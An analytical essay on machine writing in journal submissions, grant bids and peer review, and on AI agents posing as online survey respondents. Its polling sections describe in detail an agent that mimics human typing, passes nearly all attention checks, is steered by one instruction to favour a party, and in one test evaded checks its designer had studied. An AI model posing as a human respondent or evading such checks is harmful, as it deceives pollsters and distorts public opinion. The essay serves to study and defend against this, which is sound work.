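The most detailed evidence comes from *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the management journal Organization Science by four of its editors. They analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each paper's abstract with Pangram, an AI detector, from 0% (human) to 100% (machine). In a sample of 230 full papers, heavy AI use in the abstract usually meant heavy use throughout, though individual papers varied a lot. Nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT scored low, but by February 2026 most showed some AI use.

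Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes the first year of ChatGPT, so if chatbots were already adding papers in 2023, the true rise was larger.

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the rise to AI, because submissions with little or no AI writing fell while the others grew. But the same pattern could appear if AI had caused none of the rise. Suppose a journal's submissions grow from 100 to 142 because the field is growing, and half of the original authors and all the new ones start using chatbots. The journal now receives 50 human-written papers and 92 with AI writing. Papers with AI writing have increased by more than total submissions have, but 50 of them would have been submitted anyway and the other 42 came from the field's growth.

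The editors' decisions are more informative. An invitation to revise is the usual step before a journal accepts a paper.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did as well as those with almost none, and papers with heavy use did much worse. The last column makes this gap look larger than it is. Of the 144 papers in the top band that went to reviewers, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation on record, presumably because they had arrived recently. Among reviewed papers with a recorded decision, 15% of those in the top band got an invitation, compared with 23% in the lowest. Most of the difference arises earlier, when editors decide which papers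 to send to reviewers.

Those editors may have been reacting to style. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably didn't recognise the papers as machine-written, and found that AI use predicted rejection even among papers that were equally easy to read. But people who often use chatbots can be good at spotting their prose, and an editor who is tired of it may give a paper less of a chance. The study didn't include verdicts from readers who couldn't see the style.

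When the researchers compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer predicted rejection. This suggests that papers with heavy AI use do badly mainly because of who tends to write them, and less because AI makes a given author's work worse. The comparison isn't conclusive, because authors may save AI for their weakest papers or for those they most want to improve. Gartenberg and colleagues point out that the journal has the same extra reading to do either way.

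The results also offer little support for the hope that AI would help good researchers who write poor English. The journal rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when all the authors worked in countries where English isn't the main language, and using AI did not narrow that gap. But the comparison includes only submitted papers, so it can't show whether AI helped some authors write papers they would otherwise have abandoned.

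If the journal had rejected unread every paper that scored above 70%, it would have had 10% fewer submissions to read and lost 3% of its invitations to revise. A 30% threshold would have cut the reading by 25% of submissions and lost 11% of the invitations, or 55 papers that editors thought promising. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic rejection and would use the scores only to decide which papers need a closer look first.

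The journal has so far kept almost all heavily machine-written papers out of print, but this has required many more volunteers. It has gone from six deputy editors to 11, and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 papers a year.

### Who writes more with a language model

A study of preprints gives more support to the idea that AI helps people write up real research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The researchers included Ginsparg, arXiv's founder.

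To infer who used AI, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to estimate whether a later abstract's vocabulary looked more like a person's or the model's. They counted authors as AI users from their first flagged paper onwards, and compared their output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. They left out the core fields of AI research, where output was growing quickly anyway.

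Authors who began using AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but we would expect this pattern if poor English had been holding back people with results to report.

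The size of these gains is uncertain, because the method assumes that authors started using AI when one of their papers was first flagged. An author has more chances to be flagged in a year with six papers than in a year with one, so the first flag is likely to fall in a productive period. This makes AI appear to have caused the productivity. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

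They also found that AI users cited newer work and, on two of the three servers, more books. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened a wider range of documents than those who came through Google. These results suggest that some researchers used AI to find things to read. The citations alone would be weaker evidence, since a model can add a book to a reference list without the author opening it.

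### When difficult prose stopped marking better papers

Both studies measured prose with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which gives higher numbers to easier text:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, an abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. If the author swaps in longer words until the average is 2.1 syllables, the score drops to about 4, even though the argument hasn't changed. At Organization Science, the average abstract's score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026, and heavily machine-written abstracts were the hardest to read.

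The formula counts only syllables and sentence lengths, so Gartenberg and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a decline in writing quality. On their other measures, machine-written abstracts had more jargon but less passive voice, less hedging and more specific details.

Kusumegi and colleagues inverted the same score, treating complex prose as a possible sign of careful, sophisticated work. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. This is a useful check because the ICLR papers had all been reviewed, whereas many recent preprints hadn't had time to be published.

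An editor who still takes complex prose as a good sign will now be misled by the papers that took the least work to write. Complex prose was never a dependable sign, and at Organization Science, papers with harder prose were rejected slightly more often.

Reviewers still reward good presentation. *Certification under Cheap Generation* analyses scores for ICLR papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that, among papers with the same marks for soundness and contribution, those with higher marks for presentation were more likely to be accepted. The link between presentation and acceptance was about a third as strong as the link between contribution and acceptance. Rewarding presentation is partly reasonable, because a clear paper is more useful than a muddled one, but it also gives authors a reason to have a model polish weak work.

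### Grant bids and small journals

Funders have seen an even steeper rise than Organization Science. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how science is funded, collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

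The bids also seem to have got better. In 2025, 5% fell short of the quality threshold for further consideration, down from 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). If the extra bids were obvious junk, that share should have risen. But assessors apply the threshold by reading the bids, so if a model can make a weak project sound feasible, more bids will pass whether or not the projects have improved. Some of the change may also predate ChatGPT, which came out four years after the comparison starts.

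James Wilsdon, the director of RoRI, and Geraint Rees of University College London presented the figures in Nature. They think AI has played a significant part but say they can't yet pinpoint its effect. They want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on the track records of researchers and their teams.

Falling success rates could also explain much of the growth. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that over seven years, applications to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, rose by more than 80% while the number of grants it awarded halved. That would cut an applicant's chance of success to little more than a quarter of what it was. A fall from 30% to about 8%, for example, would raise the average number of bids needed to win a grant from three or four to 12. The extra bids lower everyone's chances further, which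 leads to still more bids. AI makes it easier to apply more often, but researchers would have a reason to do so without it.

Journal submissions are accelerating in a similar way. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), a post by Josh Dahl on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, gives figures for journals that use ScholarOne, the submission system he runs. These journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% rise the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter and 20% at those getting more than 1,500.

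Small journals often have part-time editors and weak screening, so people with poor papers may be targeting them. Dahl notes that honest authors looking for accessible journals would produce the same pattern. Part of the growth at small journals may also be a statistical effect. If Dahl's groups are based on submissions in 2025, the smallest group includes new journals and journals that happened to receive unusually few papers that quarter, and both would tend to grow. The percentages also make the small journals' share of the problem look larger than it is. A rise from 10 papers to 18 is 80% but adds only eight papers, while a rise from 1,500 to 1,800 is 20% and adds 300.

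Rejections are more informative than totals. Between 2022 and 2025, decisions on ScholarOne rose by 43%, but rejections without review rose by 72%. There were 1.69 of these rejections for every accepted paper in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that accepted papers grew by only about 17%, so some of the extra work was good enough to publish, but most of it wasn't accepted. That could be because it was bad, or because many journals accept a fairly fixed number of papers and raised their standards.

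### The scan of ICLR 2026

Reviewers also use models, often to write entire reviews. In November 2025, many authors at ICLR complained about the reviews they had received for the 2026 conference, and one researcher offered a bounty for an analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detectors on all of the conference's papers and reviews, which ICLR makes public. The detectors classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews as fully machine-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. Only 9% of the papers had more than 50% machine-written text.

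Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. The company also ran it on human-written reviews from 2022, and it classed none of them as fully machine-written. Probably few of the 15,899 reviews, then, were written entirely by humans. But a model may have written some of them from a reviewer's own detailed notes.

ICLR had already required reviewers to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for it. In its first response, ICLR said it would use detectors only to decide what a person should check, and that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) later explained that the conference ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Area chairs could consider this when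 reporting low-quality reviews, and the conference would drop reviewers who were reported repeatedly.

ICLR's organisers also screened papers with a program that looked up every reference and flagged those it couldn't find. It made many mistakes, such as flagging foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated, so at least three people checked each submission with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected the submissions confirmed to contain invented references and allowed appeals.

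ICLR treated machine writing as a reason to look for faults, whereas the NeurIPS position track and ICML punished people for using AI where the rules forbade it. A careful reviewer who had a model write up their judgement was unlikely to be penalised at ICLR. But somebody has to find the faults, and ICLR was already asking area chairs to do an unusual amount of work.

### Kinder scores for weaker papers

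Emi found that the more AI a review contained, the higher the score it gave, and that machine-written reviews were longer. But a researcher's blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, notes that earlier analyses had found AI reviews harsher. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate for ICLR 2024 that an AI-assisted review gave a higher score than the human review it was paired with only 53.4% of the time.

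Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, human reviewers gave papers without signs of AI an average of 5.12 out of 10 and AI-assisted papers 4.15. Reviewers who used AI gave them 5.37 and 4.78. The increase was much larger for AI-assisted papers, so it looks as if models favor AI-assisted writing.

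Sharma and colleagues found a simpler explanation: reviewers who used AI were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. When the researchers had models write whole reviews, the scores were so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad ones. This problem was much less pronounced when people used AI to help with their own reviews.

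High scores alone would do little harm, because a conference could accept the top quarter of papers instead of everything above a fixed mark. Bunched scores are worse, since they make the ranking depend on small, perhaps meaningless differences.

Newer models haven't solved this. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 150 papers. When told that the authors had used no AI, three of the reviewers rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, whereas ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026. Most of the reviewers gave a paper nearly the same score when asked twice, but they disagreed widely with one another, so an organiser who used only one could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

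How closely a model's review scores match human ones depends heavily on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models' scores for 50 ICLR papers with the average human scores. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the other two models' scores were essentially unrelated to it.

### Whether the reviews are useful

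*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the same 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that Pangram had labelled as human or machine-written. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, scores from the human reviews ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from the machine-written reviews.

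This comparison is unfair to the machine-written reviews in two ways. The area chairs knew which reviews the detectors had flagged and may have ignored those scores when making their recommendations, which would make the scores poor predictors even if the reviews were good. ICLR papers also had about four reviews each, and a typical paper in the comparison probably had one machine-written review and two or three human ones. An average of three scores is usually more accurate than a single score, whoever wrote the reviews.

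Baumann and colleagues have stronger evidence that machine-written reviews are alike. They had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers and found that the AI reviews of a paper resembled one another more than the human reviews did. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases from human reviewers appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

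Conferences use several reviewers so that their mistakes cancel out, and this works less well when the reviews are similar. Suppose each reviewer's score is typically off by 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average of four scores is typically off by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four is typically off by about 1.6 points, and the average of 100 is still off by about 1.4.

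At Organization Science, more than 30% of recent reviews showed some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared these with other reviews of the same papers and with other reviews by the same people. Reviews with more AI writing were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. That shift is worrying because mistakes in the data are among those authors most need someone else to find. Gartenberg and colleagues found no sign that these reviews changed editors' decisions, perhaps because editors relied on the human reviews.

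But human review doesn't set a high standard. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a test in which two panels assessed the same 65 medical grant proposals, and their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an error that researchers had planted in a paper. AAAI's AI reviewer caught 64% of the errors planted in its own test. Those errors were different, but a conference that relied only on people would probably miss many errors that a model could find.

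ICML's randomised comparison of its two reviewing policies is the fairest test of letting reviewers use AI. Papers under the permissive policy got reviews that were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. About half of that advantage disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. When they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers who were allowed to use AI and reviewers who were not, the ratings were the same. Allowing limited help from AI evidently made little difference to the quality of reviews.

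### AI advice to human reviewers

A model can also criticise a human review. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at ICLR 2025 by randomly choosing about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive private advice. An hour after a reviewer posted a chosen review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and rude remarks. The system sent its advice only if it passed checks by other models. If a reviewer had written that an experiment was unconvincing, for example, the advice might be to say which experiment would be better. The system cost about 50 cents per review.

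Of the reviewers who got advice, 27% updated their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated one in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviewers who had taken most of the advice. This shows that the advice helped when reviewers followed it, but not that it improved the average review by much. Reviewers adopted fewer than one in five of the suggestions.

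Authors wrote replies that were 6% longer when their reviewer had been selected for advice, and the reviewers' answers were also about 6% longer. The advice had no clear effect on acceptance. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is probably the best-supported use of AI in reviewing so far. Reviewers still have to read the paper and form a view, so their reviews should keep more of their variety. But it takes more of reviewers' time, which is what conferences lack most.

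### Incentives, paper mills and growth

Universities that count publications give their staff a reason to submit more papers, and a stronger one when each paper takes less work. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* argues that counting papers used to be tolerable because publishing in a top journal took years of work, so the count was some evidence of quality. If so, the count, like the cover letter, was informative because it took effort to produce, and both are losing their meaning because they now take less.

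Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether such incentives matter. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including Organization Science. The researchers identified 48 schools whose output in those journals then rose sharply, and matched each with a school that had published about as much before the ranking but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to Organization Science rose by about 1.2 papers a year more at each responsive school, on average, than at the others. All of this extra growth was in papers with at least some AI writing.

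This supports the view that incentives and AI work together. But the researchers chose the responsive schools because their output had grown up to 2020, and a school whose output has grown for 15 years may well keep publishing more without AI. The effect is also small, at about 58 papers a year across the 48 schools, so most of the journal's growth must have come from elsewhere or from pressures that both groups share.

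Paper mills could also explain some of the growth at small journals, since AI makes their papers cheaper to write, but neither Dahl's figures nor the two studies of authors separate mill papers from others. Dahl suspects that ordinary researchers account for more of the growth. Hiring a mill means finding a seller, paying and knowing that you are cheating, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to draft a paper can tell themselves that the research is still their own.

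Some fields have grown, which also raises submissions. ICLR's submissions rose by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to Thakkar and colleagues, but interest in AI was booming, so its totals are weak evidence of machine writing. Field growth is a less likely explanation for the rise at a management journal such as Organization Science, though its submissions were rising before ChatGPT and jumped by 20% during the pandemic.

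### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different about who is sending the extra papers and how good the research is.

| Main cause | Papers per author | Research quality, ignoring the prose |
|---|---|---|
| People can now write up sound work | Up, most where English was an obstacle | About the same |
| Employers reward publication counts | Up, most where the rewards are largest | Lower |
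| Paper mills | Little change, with many names that appear once | Very low, often with invented data |
| The field is growing | Little change | About the same |

Journals and funders already have the records to check the middle column. ScholarOne, for instance, could report how much of its 33% growth came from new authors and how much from existing authors submitting more. Journals would then need to look more closely at the new authors, since a first-time submitter could be a doctoral student or a paper mill's customer.

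To check the last column, experts would have to judge papers without being swayed by the writing. A journal could take random samples of its submissions from 2021 and 2026, have one model restate every paper's question, methods and results in the same plain format, and ask experts to rate the restatements without knowing the year. People would have to check the restatements, because the model might repair a weak argument. For papers with data, someone could also rerun the analysis. If the newer papers did as well as the older ones, the growth would be mostly sound work. If they did worse, comparing authors at universities that reward publication counts with authors at other universities would help show whether incentives were responsible.

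In a fair test of reviews, each paper would get one human and one machine-written review in the same format, and the area chair wouldn't know which was which. Researchers could plant errors in some papers, with the authors' consent, and see which reviews caught them. Years later, they could also check whether the human or machine scores better predicted which results held up.

Funders could learn the most by awarding some grants at random. Rees and Wilsdon expect reviewers to face so many good-looking bids that their choices become largely arbitrary. If that is already happening, a funder would lose little by holding a lottery among the bids that pass its quality threshold. It could then compare the achievements of winners whose bids were heavily machine-written with those of the other winners.

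## Whether machines are already answering polls

An editor or employer can at least judge the quality of machine-written text, but a pollster can't judge a tick beside a candidate's name that way. Respondents typically earn only a dollar or two for a whole online survey. But a poll result is an average in which a false answer counts as much as a true one, so a few dozen false answers can change which candidate appears to be ahead.

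The polls most at risk use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. A synthetic respondent is an AI agent that fills in a survey while posing as one of these people. Its owner may want the payment or want to change the result.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood describes a synthetic respondent he built to see whether existing checks would catch it. The program starts each survey with a randomly drawn persona that includes an age, education, income, state and party. One part of the program reads the questions, describes any pictures and transcribes any videos. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then picks answers that fit the persona and its earlier answers. The first part enters them with human-like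 pauses, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

Westwood gave the agent each of 20 attention checks 300 times. These are questions meant to expose careless or automated answers, and the agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also set tasks that are easy for a model but beyond most people, such as writing code in an old programming language, and the agent declined 97.7% of them. A survey cost about five cents to complete, compared with a standard payment of $1.50.

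A short instruction to favour one party was enough to change how the model voted. The share of runs in which it chose the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97% or fell to 1%, depending on which party the instruction favoured, while the personas' stated party barely changed. Checking that the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have revealed the manipulation.

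The 99.8% figure shows only that the agent's answers didn't reveal it as a machine. To save time, Westwood had the model generate its answers directly, without the part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard, so the figure doesn't rule out detection through typing and mouse movements.

### How 10 to 52 answers could flip a poll

Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led, and that 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

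In a poll of 1,600 people where 784 choose candidate A and 752 choose B, A leads by 2 percentage points. Adding 33 false respondents who all choose B would put B ahead by 785 to 784. The number needed is roughly the lead multiplied by the sample size, so 10 to 52 false responses would reverse leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points. The margin of error on one candidate's share is about 2.5 points in a poll this size, and B would need about 74 false responses to lead by that much. The margin of error on the gap between the two candidates is nearly twice as wide, and B would need about 115 to lead by more than that.

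One flipped poll would do limited harm. If a candidate's true lead is 2 points, chance alone will put the opponent ahead in about one in five polls of 1,600 people. Averaging many polls tends to cancel out chance errors, but not coordinated ones. Westwood simulated an attacker who got into five of ten polls and found that fewer than 30 false responses in each sample of 1,500 could make a narrow lead look like a tie. Thirty false responses in each of the five polls would shift the lead in those polls by about 2 points and the average of all ten by about 1.

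Agents run only for the money would do less damage, because they have no instructions to favour a candidate. Without such instructions, 56% of Westwood's runs chose the Democrat and 38% the Republican. If 3% of respondents in a tied race were agents like these, the Democrat would appear to lead by about half a point. That error is small, but it wouldn't average out across polls if most agents leaned the same way. Models can also exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports both effects in openly AI-generated samples tested by the Pew Research Center.

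### Getting into a panel

Westwood gave his agent the survey it took. He acknowledges that to affect a real poll, an attacker would also need accounts on the panel, and the panel would have to select them. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and picks 1,600 at random for each poll. Each false account then has a 1.6% chance of selection, so an attacker who wants 33 false answers needs about 2,000 accounts. Surveys that recruit whoever is browsing a website offer much less protection, and Westwood considers them the most vulnerable.

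In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood blurred three problems: people who use a model to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that stay undetected in a panel for months. They say he demonstrated the second and nobody has demonstrated the third. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their letter. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, and another used to advise it. The distinction is still sound, because a panel can watch an account across many surveys, whereas Westwood's checks covered only one.

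### Prolific's own study

Prolific has tried to show that it keeps AI agents out of its panel. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the company, describes the first test in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. Five agents, including one that Prolific's engineers built, each completed a survey 25 times, and people with good records on the platform completed the same survey. Prolific's check flagged all 125 surveys done by AI and none of the 124 done by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

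The company and its collaborators then applied the check to 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, where they made up 11% to 16%. The flagged responses were poor. When the researchers had language models take the survey, the models did better than people on nearly every measure, so the flagged respondents were probably scripted bots rather than language models.

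Prolific has an interest in this result. It funded the study and employs two of the authors, and researchers who believe its panel is full of agents will stop paying for it. The validation sample was also small. The check raised no false alarms among 124 people, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. The 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, so they are weak evidence of how the check would handle a sixth. The study found only crude bots, but it would have found the same if more capable agents had evaded the check.

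Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to work on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody could verify its claims, because the company hadn't let outside researchers use the check. Gordon makes a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld the scripts that enter the agent's answers into surveys. Gordon has invited him to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Both have a reason for secrecy, since either program would be useful to a fraudster.

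### Seven platforms, October 2026

The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 tests for AI into a survey and first gave it in person to 211 people to learn how often real people fail them. Several tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The researchers kept five that people rarely failed and agents often did. One looked for unnaturally fast or even typing, and two used instructions in invisible text, much like those ICML hid in its papers. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five, while every run by three commercial agents following simple instructions did.

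| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

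The last column probably overstates the number of agents. People at home can look up an answer or paste in text, which nobody did with a research assistant in the room, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this could make some people fail. The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 people, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it statistically from the 2.4% for people tested in person. This helps reconcile their results with Prolific's own figure of 1% or less, since Prolific counted only fully automated respondents. Both studies found MTurk by far the worst, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

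The tests could also have missed good agents, so the researchers asked independent experts to build some. The six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey failed every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

That is a strong argument against a wave of undetectable agents run for profit, at least for now, but not against political manipulation. An attacker who needed 52 false answers could produce them for $324 and wouldn't care about the loss. Getting the accounts would be harder than paying for the computing.

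CloudResearch, another recruitment company, has found a few agents like this in real surveys. In the undated post *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson puts fully autonomous agents at less than 0.1% of the company's traffic. Most were crude, but a handful were sophisticated and expensive. CloudResearch, too, has an interest in a low figure, and its figure leaves out any agents it missed.

Estimates based only on odd-looking data are less trustworthy. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because of its response times. After a critic challenged this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, the team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the response times couldn't show that bots were present.

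### When the bad data come from people

Many survey researchers think dishonest or careless people are a bigger problem than agents. In 2020, a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Later attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the data. If 4% of respondents say yes to everything, perhaps to qualify for more surveys, a survey will suggest that about 10 million American adults do something that nobody does.

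Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied who gives such answers on MTurk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they showed supposedly American respondents with a history of bad data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers then held video interviews with suspected bots and found that they were people, many of whom spoke little English. They also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk accounts.

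The studies provide convincing evidence about the accounts they examined, but they ran from 2018 to 2023, before agents could do the same work. The trade in accounts could also give a future operator of agents the accounts that Westwood's program lacked. Someone who already controls 50 American accounts and pays people to use them could replace those people with software. Westwood agrees that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money.

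Pollsters can also fabricate data themselves. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 to inventing survey data. Several major poll aggregators had used its numbers, and one removed 17 of the firm's polls. Somebody who wants to distort a polling average may find it easier to create a fake polling firm than to get thousands of AI agents into a survey panel.

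### Pasted answers to open questions

A person who answers an open-ended question by pasting in a chatbot's reply is still a real member of the panel, and may answer the multiple-choice questions honestly. Pasted replies do little harm to an election poll, which is mostly multiple choice, but they can ruin a study of how people explain their views.

Estimates of language model use in surveys vary because researchers count different things. Nearly one-third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model for at least one of the surveys they had ever taken, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but some may have done so for reasons other than using a language model.

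Xu and Malkin (2026) used a stricter measure in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In the summer of 2025 they ran a five-minute survey about drones and flagged people who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, and found no AI agents on either platform. Asked who they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people.

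The suspected chatbot users also did worse on a multiple-choice question about what they had just read. About 67% got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answer it easily, so these people had probably clicked through that part carelessly themselves. Old-fashioned attention checks may therefore still catch people who paste in chatbot answers, even though Westwood's agent passed them.

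Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people they asked not to use AI, and four of the 50 they didn't ask. That difference could be due to chance. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, which reduced chatbot use, but 29% of respondents then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.

### Watching how respondents behave

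Detectors of machine text are little help against agents, because survey answers are short and an agent can write in its persona's style. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate real respondents to three surveys and found that existing detectors did little better than guessing. The researchers did better by comparing all of a respondent's answers. The agents answered more optional questions than people did, and their answers varied less in length.

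One detection method caught 27.7% of agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. In a poll of 1,600 respondents that included 16 agents, it would catch about four agents and wrongly flag about 79 people. It could be useful as one signal among several, but not as grounds for discarding answers.

Checks on typing, browsers and devices did much better in the tests by Prolific and by Zhang and colleagues. They add little to the price of a survey, and researchers can run some of them without a panel company's help. They are most effective while outsiders don't know exactly how they work, since the only autonomous agent to evade Zhang's tests was the one whose designer had seen them. Pollsters would have to keep changing the checks, and could never fully explain to respondents why they were rejected.

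### Checking who respondents are

Identity checks make false accounts harder to get. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show a government ID and a matching selfie. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes a panel that requires an American mobile number from a paid carrier, compares members' details with public records such as the voter file, and limits how many surveys they can take. The limit reduces the profit from a false account. An account that can take only five $1.50 surveys a week earns $7.50, which may be too little to justify using a stolen identity.

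When Westwood's paper won a PNAS prize in April 2026, he said the technology to verify human participation existed and "we just need the will to implement it" (Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026)). But he warns in the paper that checking who starts a survey doesn't guarantee that the same person finishes it. A personhood credential would have the same gap. Nearly 11% of Connect's respondents failed at least one of Zhang's tests despite the ID check, although some of them may have been real people pasting in text.

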